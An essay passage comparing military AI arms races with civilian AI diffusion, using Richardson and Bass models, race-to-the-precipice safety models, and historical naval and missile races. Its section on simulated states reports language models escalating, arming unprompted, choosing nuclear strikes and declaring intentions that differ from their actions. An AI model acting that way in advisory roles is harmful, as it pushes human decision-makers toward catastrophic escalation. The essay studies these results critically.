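# How arms-race escalation in military AI differs from the spread of civilian AI

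## The claim and the terms it depends on

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as reading satellite images, planning supplies, picking out targets or steering a drone. Much of it uses the same methods as the AI in offices and hospitals, and some of it comes from the same companies. A common claim is that the two nonetheless spread differently. On this account, civilian AI spreads through the economy over decades, only as fast as people and firms change how they work. Military AI is said to move in fast cycles in which one state invests or shows off a weapon, its rival responds, and the response prompts another round, too quickly for governments to regulate.

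The claim draws on two fields. Economists and historians of technology study how inventions spread, and scholars of international relations study why states arm. The two groups share some terms, especially "race", but do not always mean the same thing by them.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

The best-known recent version of the civilian half of the claim is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, one that improves over time and finds uses across most of the economy, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. Their argument is about the gap between a technical advance and its effects. In their terms, invention is developing new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots,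 and innovation is developing products that use those methods. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption rises, including any changes to organisations, habits and laws that good use requires. Narayanan's slides on the paper follow one case through the stages: language models, then a code editor built on them, then individuals making simple apps with it, then software tailored to each user.

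New methods can arrive suddenly, but safety is one of the things that limit how fast the later stages can go. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic. It seemed accurate when Epic validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied on information that exists only once somebody suspects an infection. Such mistakes are hard to catch in complex models, and they make users and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 applications that use machine learning to make decisions about individuals and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

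The other limit is organisational. Electric power brought factories little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, according to a study by the economic historian Paul David that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades for the same reason.

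Rapid progress in the models does not refute this view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, though they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve themselves (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025). They also warn against mistaking deployment for diffusion. A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion, which is what matters, depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

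Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument because it "involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics" that need a deeper analysis than their essay could give. They do not say that military AI spreads faster than civilian AI, but a comparison elsewhere in the essay suggests why it might. They point out that states ran an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power. The harm from a reactor accident falls mostly on the country that built the reactor, and in many countries public backlash badly hampered the industry. A weapon is meant to harm someone else, so harm at home and the resulting backlash do less to limit its development.

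Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, took up the excluded case in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (March 2026). Sullivan argues that armed forces are adopting AI much faster than civilian institutions because rivalry rewards early use, other people bear most of the harm when it fails, and secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting errors. He reads the exclusion as a concession that military AI is an exception, which goes a little further than the original text. His evidence is mostly that armies are using AI in current wars and leaders are ordering more of it, which is consistent with fast diffusion but doesn't measure it.

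### Two meanings of escalation

An arms race is a competitive military build-up in which each side builds at least partly because the other does. This creates an action-reaction loop in which one side invests or shows a capability, the rival responds, and the response prompts a further move. Two states that both buy AI only because it has become cheap and useful are not in an arms race, even if their spending rises side by side.

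An arms race can escalate even if neither side wants a war. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. Arbel and Tokson (2026) suggest in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that American talk of an AI race with China could create such a dilemma where none existed, because each round of investment gives the other side more evidence that the race is real and urgent.

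Commercial competitors also react to each other's moves. Arbel and Tokson recount how OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. The company said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same type. This was a kind of race even though nobody was arming, so rivalry alone cannot be what separates military from civilian AI. If the two differ, the difference probably lies in why organisations adopt existing tools and how quickly they learn to use them.

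"Escalation" can also mean the worsening of a particular confrontation or war. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, described an extreme form, which he calls a "flash war", in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast *80,000 Hours*. Automated systems on both sides would react to each other faster than people could follow, much as trading algorithms have done in sudden stock-market crashes. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices swing too far, but war has no equivalent.

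Crisis escalation and arms build-ups affect each other. States may build faster systems because their rivals do, and faster systems leave less time to think in a crisis. But a border clash can escalate between states that have not raised their military spending in years, and a build-up can last decades without a war. Diffusion takes years, so it should be compared with build-ups. Crises are relevant to the comparison only where the fear of losing one gives states a reason to arm.

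### Four kinds of military AI

The term "military AI" covers systems that have little in common, so a single speed for all of them would be misleading. The Takshashila Institution's *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (2024) lists weapons, decision support, battlefield healthcare, logistics and maintenance, and data analysis, and finds that armed forces use all of these with varying sophistication. Four groups are enough to compare speeds.

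Office and logistics software drafts documents, answers staff questions and predicts which parts will need repair. It is the military AI closest to civilian AI, and is often the same product. One example is the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which Sullivan describes as backed by contracts with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sullivan says the Pentagon has already deployed advanced AI tools to millions of personnel. That figure describes access, so the distinction between deployment and diffusion applies to defense ministries as well as to the public.

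Intelligence and targeting software sifts images and other data and recommends possible targets to commanders. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) that this software is not a weapon. A military first decides to begin an operation, then selects targets, and only then uses particular weapons. Such decision-support software is used in the second step. Humans then decide whether to proceed and, if they do, pass the target to operators, whose weapons may or may not have any autonomy. An army can change this kind of software without building new hardware, which is one reason to expect it to spread faster than weapons.

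An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Horowitz and Kahn treat autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how much discretion the weapon has and how people choose to use it. They also stress that autonomy in weapons is old. In 1916 the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised it would guide boats and torpedoes to their targets. By the 1980s the United States had fielded the Patriot missile system and a shipborne gun, the Close-In Weapon System, which can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Such weapons often run on older or narrower AI than today's chatbots. Their onboard software has to do a limited job and pass tests, and Horowitz and Kahn see no clear use yet for large language models there. Advances in language models therefore do not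 necessarily lead to advances in autonomous weapons.

How fast autonomous weapons seem to spread depends on which system you count from. If you start with the Patriot, they have been spreading for four decades, about as slowly as electricity did. They have hardly started to spread if you start with cooperative drone swarms, which Scharre told Rodriguez would probably arrive over the next several decades. Starting with the small drones of the 2020s gives a much faster rate than either.

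People use cyber tools to find software flaws, break into networks or detect intruders. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest here, because cyber operations already take place inside computers and do not depend on the logistics that hold back physical warfare. Civilian and military uses also overlap heavily, because attackers can use the same flaws that defenders want to repair. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Google has built language models into its tools for testing open-source software, where they help uncover security flaws.

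### The dispute over "arms race"

In 2015 prominent AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Politicians and officials have since spoken of a race with less alarm. Arbel and Tokson report that the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, has ordered the integration of AI into a range of military systems, arguing that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins".

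Many specialists think the phrase "AI arms race" is wrong. In an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis objects that AI is a software tool, not a weapon, and that companies seeking revenue build most of it. Past arms races could be measured by counting battleships or missiles, he argues, but nobody agrees on what to count in AI. He adds that nobody talked of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal. Scharre had made a similar case in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), comparing AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. So had Horowitz in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which added that if private companies drive the technology, its military applications could spread quickly between countries even without an arms race, leaving the first adopter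 with little advantage.

Scharre's objection has since become more specific. Scharre told Rodriguez that scholars reserve the term "arms race" for above-normal defence spending driven by competition between two countries, and that AI takes far too small a share of the US defence budget to qualify. Scharre prefers to speak of an "adoption competition". In Scharre's estimate, leading American and Chinese laboratories might be six to twelve months apart, while the US military is perhaps five or ten years behind the frontier in using AI, so a laboratory lead matters much less than skill in adopting the technology. These were spoken estimates from October 2025, not measurements. If they are even roughly right, though, they count against the military half of the claim, because adoption would be the slow step in an army, as it is in a factory.

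Lewis is right that AI is not a weapon, but there could be an arms race in drones or cyber tools even if there is none in "AI". The combustion engine is not a weapon either, and states have competed in tanks and bombers. Spending is a better test because it can be measured, at least in principle, though Scharre concedes that the Defense Department itself has no good figure for what it spends on AI. Arbel and Tokson object instead that a race needs a finish line and this competition has none. That is a stronger objection to the metaphor than to the idea of a build-up. They describe an ongoing accumulation of dangerous capabilities, which is close to what scholars mean by an arms race.

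Some of the disagreement is only about what "arms race" means. Narayanan and Kapoor define an AI arms race as competitors, including companies, deploying increasingly powerful AI with inadequate oversight and control. Their definition concerns poor safeguards, not the size of arsenals. A state could match its rival drone for drone and test each one thoroughly, or it could skimp on testing without enlarging its arsenal. In a 2021 article, Scharre rejects the term "arms race" but warns that merely believing in one could lead states to field unsafe systems.

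### Three questions for the evidence

The first question is whether armed forces and firms adopt AI for different reasons. Armed forces may adopt it because their rivals do, while firms adopt it because it is profitable. Alternatively, falling costs and commercial pressure may drive both.

The speed of a military AI programme does not follow from its cause. A state may start one out of fear of its rival and still take fifteen years to make it work. A comparison with civilian AI also has to use the same stage of each, since a signed contract or a filmed test will always look quick next to the rebuilding of an economy's factories.

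The last question is whether rules can keep up, which depends on the governance lag, the time between the use of a technology and when rules that effectively constrain that use take effect. Narayanan and Kapoor regard slow regulation as a problem even at the present pace of civilian diffusion, so a long lag for weapons would not by itself show that arms racing caused it. It would have to be compared with the civilian lag.

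## What models of arms races and of adoption predict

The claim compares arms races with adoption, and each has a standard mathematical model. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician who studied the origins of the two world wars, wrote the best-known equations for an arms race. In 1969, Frank Bass published the best-known equation for adoption, to forecast sales of consumer durables. The models show how purchases would grow under each process, though neither can establish why a particular army bought a particular drone. The two growth patterns are harder to tell apart than the claim suggests.

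### Richardson's equations

Call the arms of one country x and those of its rival y. Richardson's equations give the rate at which each stock changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term ky makes the first country arm faster the more weapons its rival has, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax slows the buildup, because weapons cost money to keep and replace. The constant g covers whatever makes the country arm regardless of the rival's stock, such as an old grievance, and it can be negative if relations are friendly. In the second line, l, b and h play the same roles for the rival. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, quote Richardson's view that people follow "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical". That description fits the equations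 well, since neither country in them plans ahead or bargains.

The build-up stops when both rates are zero. The first country's rate is zero at x = (ky + g)/a, so each extra unit the rival holds eventually adds k/a units to the first country's stock. Likewise, each extra unit the first country holds eventually adds l/b units to the rival's stock, which in turn add kl/(ab) units to the first country's. If ab is larger than kl, that fraction is below one, so each round of responses is smaller than the last and the stocks settle, with x at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl). If kl is larger, each round is bigger than the one before and the stocks keep growing.

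Suppose the two countries are identical, with a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 10. If k = l = 0.3, then ab is 0.25 and kl is 0.09, and each side settles at 8/0.16, or 50 units. If the countries become twice as reactive, with k = l = 0.6, but no more hostile or ambitious, kl rises to 0.36. If they start with equal stocks, each stock then follows dx/dt = 0.1x + 10 and grows without limit. Its growth rate eventually approaches 10% per period, which doubles the stock about every seven periods.

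Two countries that react strongly to each other can either race or disarm, depending on how heavily armed they are at the start. Suppose k and l stay at 0.6 but g and h are −10, because the countries are on good terms. The rate becomes 0.1x − 10, so stocks above 100 grow without limit, while stocks below 100 shrink towards zero.

Real governments also respond late, because intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory building all take time. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay to the equations and prove that, even when ab exceeds kl, the balance becomes unstable once the delay passes a threshold. For the example that settles at 50, their formula puts the threshold at just under two periods. With a longer delay, any small difference between the countries grows into widening swings, as one overshoots while the other falls short. The mathematics falls well short of supporting their conclusion that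 beyond the threshold "peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it", since unstable stocks of arms are not a war. Their result also assumes that a country reacts late to its own stock as well as to its rival's, so slow procurement need not make a stable rivalry unstable. If a country reacts to its own stock at once and is late only in reacting to its rival's, the example still settles at 50 however long the delay.

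### The Bass model

Bass's equation tracks F, the share of eventual users who have already adopted a product:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The factor 1 − F is the share who have yet to adopt. Some people adopt independently, at a rate p. Others adopt because people around them have, at a rate qF, which rises with the share of users. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.3 a year, only about 1% of the population adopts in the first year. After about 11 years, half the population has adopted, and the rest are adopting at a rate of 16% a year. Adoption is fastest shortly before this halfway point, at about eight percentage points a year, and then slows because fewer people are left to adopt. After 20 years, 94% have adopted.

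Starting from zero, the examples develop as follows:

| Periods (arms) or years (adoption) | Arms per country, k = l = 0.3 | Arms per country, k = l = 0.6 | Share of population that has adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 65 | 11% |
| 10 | 43 | 172 | 41% |
| 20 | 49 | 639 | 94% |
| 30 | 50 | 1,909 | over 99% |

The main driver of growth is the rival's stock in the arms model and the influence of earlier users in the adoption model. Without a rival's stock to react to, a country in either arms example stops at g/a, or 20 units. Adoption without the influence of earlier users continues at the rate p and takes 69 years to reach half the population. The Bass equation also has a ceiling because it counts each adopter only once, whereas a state that already owns drones can always want more of them than its rival has.

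Neither model sets the speed of growth. A period in Richardson's model could be a month or a decade, and the coefficients in Bass's model differ from product to product. Fast early growth is also weak evidence of its cause. In the table, adoption nearly quadruples between years five and ten, while the runaway arms race grows less than threefold over the same number of periods, so someone who saw only those figures might easily mistake the civilian product for the arms race.

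The Bass model also leaves out much of what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by diffusion, because it counts first adoptions but doesn't measure whether users then reorganise anything around the product. An army could be near the top of the Bass curve and have changed almost nothing about how it fights.

### When arming is rational

Richardson's model doesn't explain why k is high between some states and low between others. Theories of the security dilemma are attempts to explain this difference. John Herz, who coined the term in 1950, traced the dilemma to the lack of any higher authority that could protect groups from one another.

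In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state that builds fortresses where defence is easy can protect itself without alarming anyone. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and every weapon could serve either purpose. Much military AI is probably hard for outsiders to classify as defensive or offensive, since similar image-recognition software can guide an interceptor or a strike drone, and a rival can't count software from a satellite. It is less clear whether AI favours attack or defence, because it can help both.

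Charles Glaser argues that whether a state should arm depends on what it wants, on its material position (its power relative to its rival's and the ease of attack) and on what each side knows about the other's motives. If a rival is probably greedy and attack is easy, restraint can leave a state exposed, and it should arm even though the rival will respond. If the rival is probably just frightened, restraint may be safer, because it shows that the state has no wish to attack. States can also arm when their circumstances do not call for it, because leaders misread the rival or because armed services and manufacturers want the weapons. On this account, arming in response to a rival can be reasonable, and dangerous circumstances could cause both an arms race and a war, which complicates any statistical test of whether races lead to wars.

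Two simple games show when trust can end an arms race. In both, a state's outcomes have values from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In a prisoner's dilemma, arming alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual arming 2 and restraint while the other arms 1. Each state does better by arming whatever the other does, so both arm and get 2 when they could have had 3. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is worth 4 and arming alone 3, with the other values unchanged. A state then prefers restraint if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. This threshold is higher when it is worse to show restraint while the other arms. If that outcome were worth −3 instead of 1, the state would have to be more than 83% sure of the other's restraint.

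In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, assurances are useless, because a state does better by arming even if it fully believes its rival will hold back. Restraint can survive only if the game repeats and each side expects the other to retaliate. In a stag hunt, credible evidence of the rival's restraint can end the race by itself. Which game applies depends on the payoffs, which people dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the argument that states should race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. In that argument, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is always the better choice. The paper argues that racing adds dangers of its own, that its benefits may be smaller than advocates think, and that it makes rivals more likely to race. If so, racing is not in a state's own interest.

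### Racing by cutting corners

Richardson's equations describe quantities of arms, but a state can also try to get ahead by fielding a system before it is safe. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. The model also includes enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

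A team that lowers its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Each team keeps cutting safety until these two effects balance. Teams cut more when there is more enmity between them. They cut less when μ is higher, because skimping on safety then improves their chances less relative to differences in skill.

More information generally makes the outcome more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of one and μ = 2. If neither knows even its own capability, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%, and if each knows both, it is 42%. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions when it is weak, and a weak team wins only when the other is weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions whenever the rival is close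 behind, even if both are strong. With a lead of 0.1, it takes only 10% of full precautions. However, public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

The model assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption for a race between two states to build a dangerous military technology. A lead improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and a parameter called decisiveness sets by how much. At a decisiveness of zero, the two states are equally likely to win. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader about a 65% chance. As decisiveness rises without limit, the result approaches that of the earlier model.

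When capabilities are public, states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect dominates only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in capability is likely to settle the outcome. In the example they plot, openness is safer than secrecy below a decisiveness of 6. Most military AI probably falls below that level, since a slightly better targeting program or drone rarely settles a conflict by itself. It is never more dangerous for a state to be ignorant of its own capability than to know it privately, but a government can hardly choose such ignorance.

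Openness also helps in a more recent model of two competing firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. So the finding that information is dangerous depends on a race in which whoever is slightly ahead wins one large prize, and the action-reaction loop in the common claim has no such prize.

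Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to illustrate how information affects a race. The launch of Sputnik led President Eisenhower to prioritise a delayed American satellite programme. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979, and no rival raced to match it because none knew how far the country had got. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it, but they do suggest that displaying a weapon can affect a race as much as building it.

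In the basic version only the winner can cause a disaster, which suits a race for a single invention better than an arms build-up in which both sides field their systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's precautions, both states take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution and gets only part of the benefit. If enmity is at its maximum, both sides' precautions count equally, and neither side knows its own capability, the level of safety falls by half unless it was at its upper limit. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, looks at the state that is behind. That state does not use a risky technology until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable.

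There is some evidence that people behave in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option gave faster progress and more money immediately, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices, which also depended on what the opponent did, how the race had begun and the fear of falling behind. The experiment tests the psychology that the models assume, though with pairs of people playing for small sums rather than with defence ministries.

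### Simulated states

Since 2024, researchers have also simulated arms races and crises with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents play fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, an agent could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. One model controlled all eight countries in each run, and the researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ten times in each of three scenarios. Military capacity rose with every model in every scenario, even where no conflict had begun and although agents could choose to disarm, a pattern the researchers called arms-race dynamics. Nuclear attacks were rare except with a version of GPT-4 that had no safety training, where they made up about 7% of actions.

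However, a rise in every agent's military capacity does not show an action-reaction loop, because it would also occur if each agent tended to pick "increase military capacities" from the list whatever the others did. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to control one country's arming and see whether the others responded. Some agents did cite a rival's weapons as their reason, but a stated reason is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour. The simulation also put actions into effect immediately, leaving out the time needed to build factories and the years countries can wait for new weapons.

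The results also depend on how the experimenter sets up the game. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the game with one small model, Mistral-7B. The average escalation score fell by 57% when they told the agents to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, which added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48%.

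Later studies use more capable models and richer games, but they mostly examine crisis escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, both against one another and against copies of themselves. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action from a 30-step ladder running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Neither side ever chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession.

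The state profiles set each side's forces at the start, so Payne's study offers little evidence about why states build arsenals, but it is relevant to k, the strength of a country's reaction. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. GPT-5.2 also escalated much further in games with a time limit, winning 75% of them, than in open-ended games, all of which it lost. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' storylines.

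Payne also built in random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. Accidents caused two of the three cases in which a side reached all-out nuclear war. Payne reports this, but a post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the totals for each model mix accidents with choices. The objection is fair for all-out war, but accidents do much less to explain why tactical nuclear use was so common or why concessions never happened.

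*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduces the situation to a repeated choice between attacking and doing nothing, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In 320 games with four models, 65% of the basic games ended in an attack. The share was 81% with three players instead of two and 42.5% when two players could exchange messages. When the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in an attack. These results fit standard theory, but the wars in the basic games did not come from an action-reaction loop. An average of 0.02 peaceful rounds preceded them, because the agents nearly always attacked in the first round, before they had seen their opponent do anything.

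Repeating a question can also change the answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios about nuclear policy to eight models in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. When the researchers gave a model the same escalation prompt five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Across the escalation scenarios, individual models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 8% to 23% of their answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

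These simulations are not strong evidence about how states behave. Training data include a great deal of writing about strategy, so a model that reasons like Jervis may be repeating his theory rather than providing independent support for it. Chupilkin says that the results do not generalise directly to states. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a wargame for NATO defence attachés, found that AI adversaries can behave too rationally, with too little of the leaders' psychology, regime interests and political volatility that affect real decisions. The simulations are more useful as a warning about the models, since governments have begun to use such systems for advice.

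### Where the two models overlap

Firms also react to rivals, which complicates the contrast between Richardson's model and Bass's. A bank may install a chatbot because other banks have one. By 1979 economists were modelling patent races between firms, and some models of AI races have a commercial setting. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed and can go faster by ignoring safety. Bass's q can also include pressure from rivals, because the equation does not distinguish between firms that copy others out of fear and firms that copy out of admiration.

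Armies also have a maximum size. If neither country in the earlier example of a runaway arms race can support more than 1,000 units, and growth slows as it nears that limit, each stock follows dx/dt = (0.1x + 10)(1 − x/1,000). Writing F for the share of the limit that a country has reached gives dF/dt = (0.01 + 0.1F)(1 − F), which is the Bass equation with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1. An arms race between two equal countries with limited budgets can therefore follow the same S-shaped curve as the spread of a household appliance, so we cannot tell from a curve of total purchases alone, however accurate, which process produced it.

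The objection defeats any simple rule that rivalry is military and imitation is civilian, but some differences remain. A firm that loses a commercial race can leave the market, but a state can't move away from its neighbours. Profit also limits how much it makes sense for a firm to spend on beating a competitor. In the 2020 model, customers may find out that a product is unsafe and refuse to buy it, which leaves the team that neglected safety with nothing. That check is much weaker for weapons, because the people they harm are usually not the customers.

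The two causes should also lead to different responses to events. If a state buys in response to a rival's arms, it should buy more after the rival expands or displays a capability, even if the technology is no cheaper or better than before, and it should slow down if the rival does. If it buys because the technology is useful and others have adopted it, its purchases should follow price, performance and the experience of similar organisations, whatever the rival has. Both causes can affect the same army, which might buy drones because its enemy has them and office software because other organisations use it.

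## Earlier arms races and earlier general-purpose technologies

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a good case for studying arms purchases made in response to a rival, because Germany fixed its building plans in law and the British Parliament argued about them ship by ship.

### Battleships after 1906

Germany began its build-up with navy laws in 1898 and 1900. According to Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), the laws' architect, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted two large warships for every three British ones, which he thought would force Britain to treat Germany as an equal. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster and had more heavy guns than any battleship afloat. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new design made all earlier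 battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, and so erased Britain's existing lead.

A German law of 1906 provided for three large ships of the new types a year, and another in 1908 raised the rate to four. Britain meanwhile slowed down. In July 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, told the House of Commons that the government had spent three years trying to set an example of restraint. In those years Britain had begun eight large armoured ships (three, three and two), while Germany had begun eleven (one, five and five). The speech is in Hansard, Parliament's official record, under *Shipbuilding naval policy*.

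By then Britain was in the middle of a naval scare. McKenna had warned in March 1909 that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912 against Britain's 20, because German yards seemed to be starting ships ahead of schedule. The government planned four ships for that year and reserved the right to add four more. In July it committed to all eight, with the second four due by March 1912. By March 1910 the naval estimates had reached £40.6 million (Hansard 1910).

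The scare rested partly on a misunderstanding. McKenna's successor, Winston Churchill, later explained that McKenna had compared Britain's building rate with Germany's potential rate, not its actual one (Hansard, 1912). Talks in Berlin in February 1912 failed, but a year later The Spectator reported Churchill as saying that the two governments practically agreed on the ratio of their fleets for the next three or four years. At the height of the race, Germany's naval budget nearly doubled and Britain's rose by over 40%, according to the International Churchill Society (2015). When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought-type ships in service or under construction and Germany had 26, short of the 30 that Tirpitz's ratio would have required.

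The British decision of 1909 was a response to Germany, though Germany was building more slowly than ministers feared. The German side fits the action-reaction loop less well. According to Hansard (1910), the German laws provided for a 1920 fleet of 38 battleships and 20 armoured cruisers, none more than 20 years old. Replacing 58 ships every 20 years means building about three a year, whatever Britain does. Bönker adds that until well after 1906 British planners worried more about France and Russia, and that shipbuilders, political parties and popular navy leagues in both countries had their own reasons for wanting ships. In Richardson's equations, much of the German programme would belong in the constant g, which does not depend on the rival's stock of arms.

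The race was also slower than the common claim suggests. Nearly four years passed between the German law of 1908 and the completion date of the last ships that Britain ordered in reply.

### The missile gap

Half a century later, the United States responded to a capability that its rival did not have. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting about mass production. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap", and in early 1961 his administration enlarged the Polaris missile submarine programme and expanded the capacity to build Minuteman land-based missiles. That September the agencies, which now had satellite photographs, cut their estimate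 to between 10 and 25 launchers, still above the true number of about four.

The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. The Soviet Union, which was in fact behind, then built more intercontinental missiles until it overtook the United States around 1970. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of this period, said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

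But mistaken intelligence can't be the whole explanation, because McNamara settled on 1,000 Minutemen well after the missile gap had vanished. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) traces the number largely to domestic bargaining. The Air Force wanted far more missiles, and a figure much below 1,000 would have been hard to defend in Congress.

### Missile defences and multiple warheads

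In the early 1960s the Soviet Union began building a ring of interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. Some American analysts thought a second, much larger network, the Tallinn line, was also a missile defence, but it turned out to be a defence against aircraft. The Pentagon's main answer was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. A defender then needs at least one interceptor for every warhead, and warheads are cheaper than interceptors.

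The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968. The Minuteman III, with three warheads, entered service in 1970, and the submarine-launched Poseidon, usually with about ten, followed in 1971. By 1975 there were 550 Minuteman IIIs with 1,650 warheads, while the Moscow missile defense system had 64 interceptors. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and began fielding them about two years later.

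McNamara described the pattern in his 1967 speech: "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race." In the same speech, he announced an American missile defence, officially a light system to defend against China.

Soviet missile defences helped to justify the American MIRV programme, but they were probably not necessary for it. The sequence from Moscow's interceptors to American and then Soviet MIRVs took more than ten years and looks like a textbook action-reaction loop. But both countries kept adding MIRVs after a 1972 treaty capped missile defences and removed the main public reason for them, which is harder to explain as a loop. Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) found that different parts of the American government had wanted the technology for different purposes, one of which was simply to hit more targets.

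### Statistical tests

Two states' military budgets can rise together for unrelated reasons, so researchers have asked whether a rival's spending helps predict a state's next budget after accounting for that state's past budgets and domestic circumstances.

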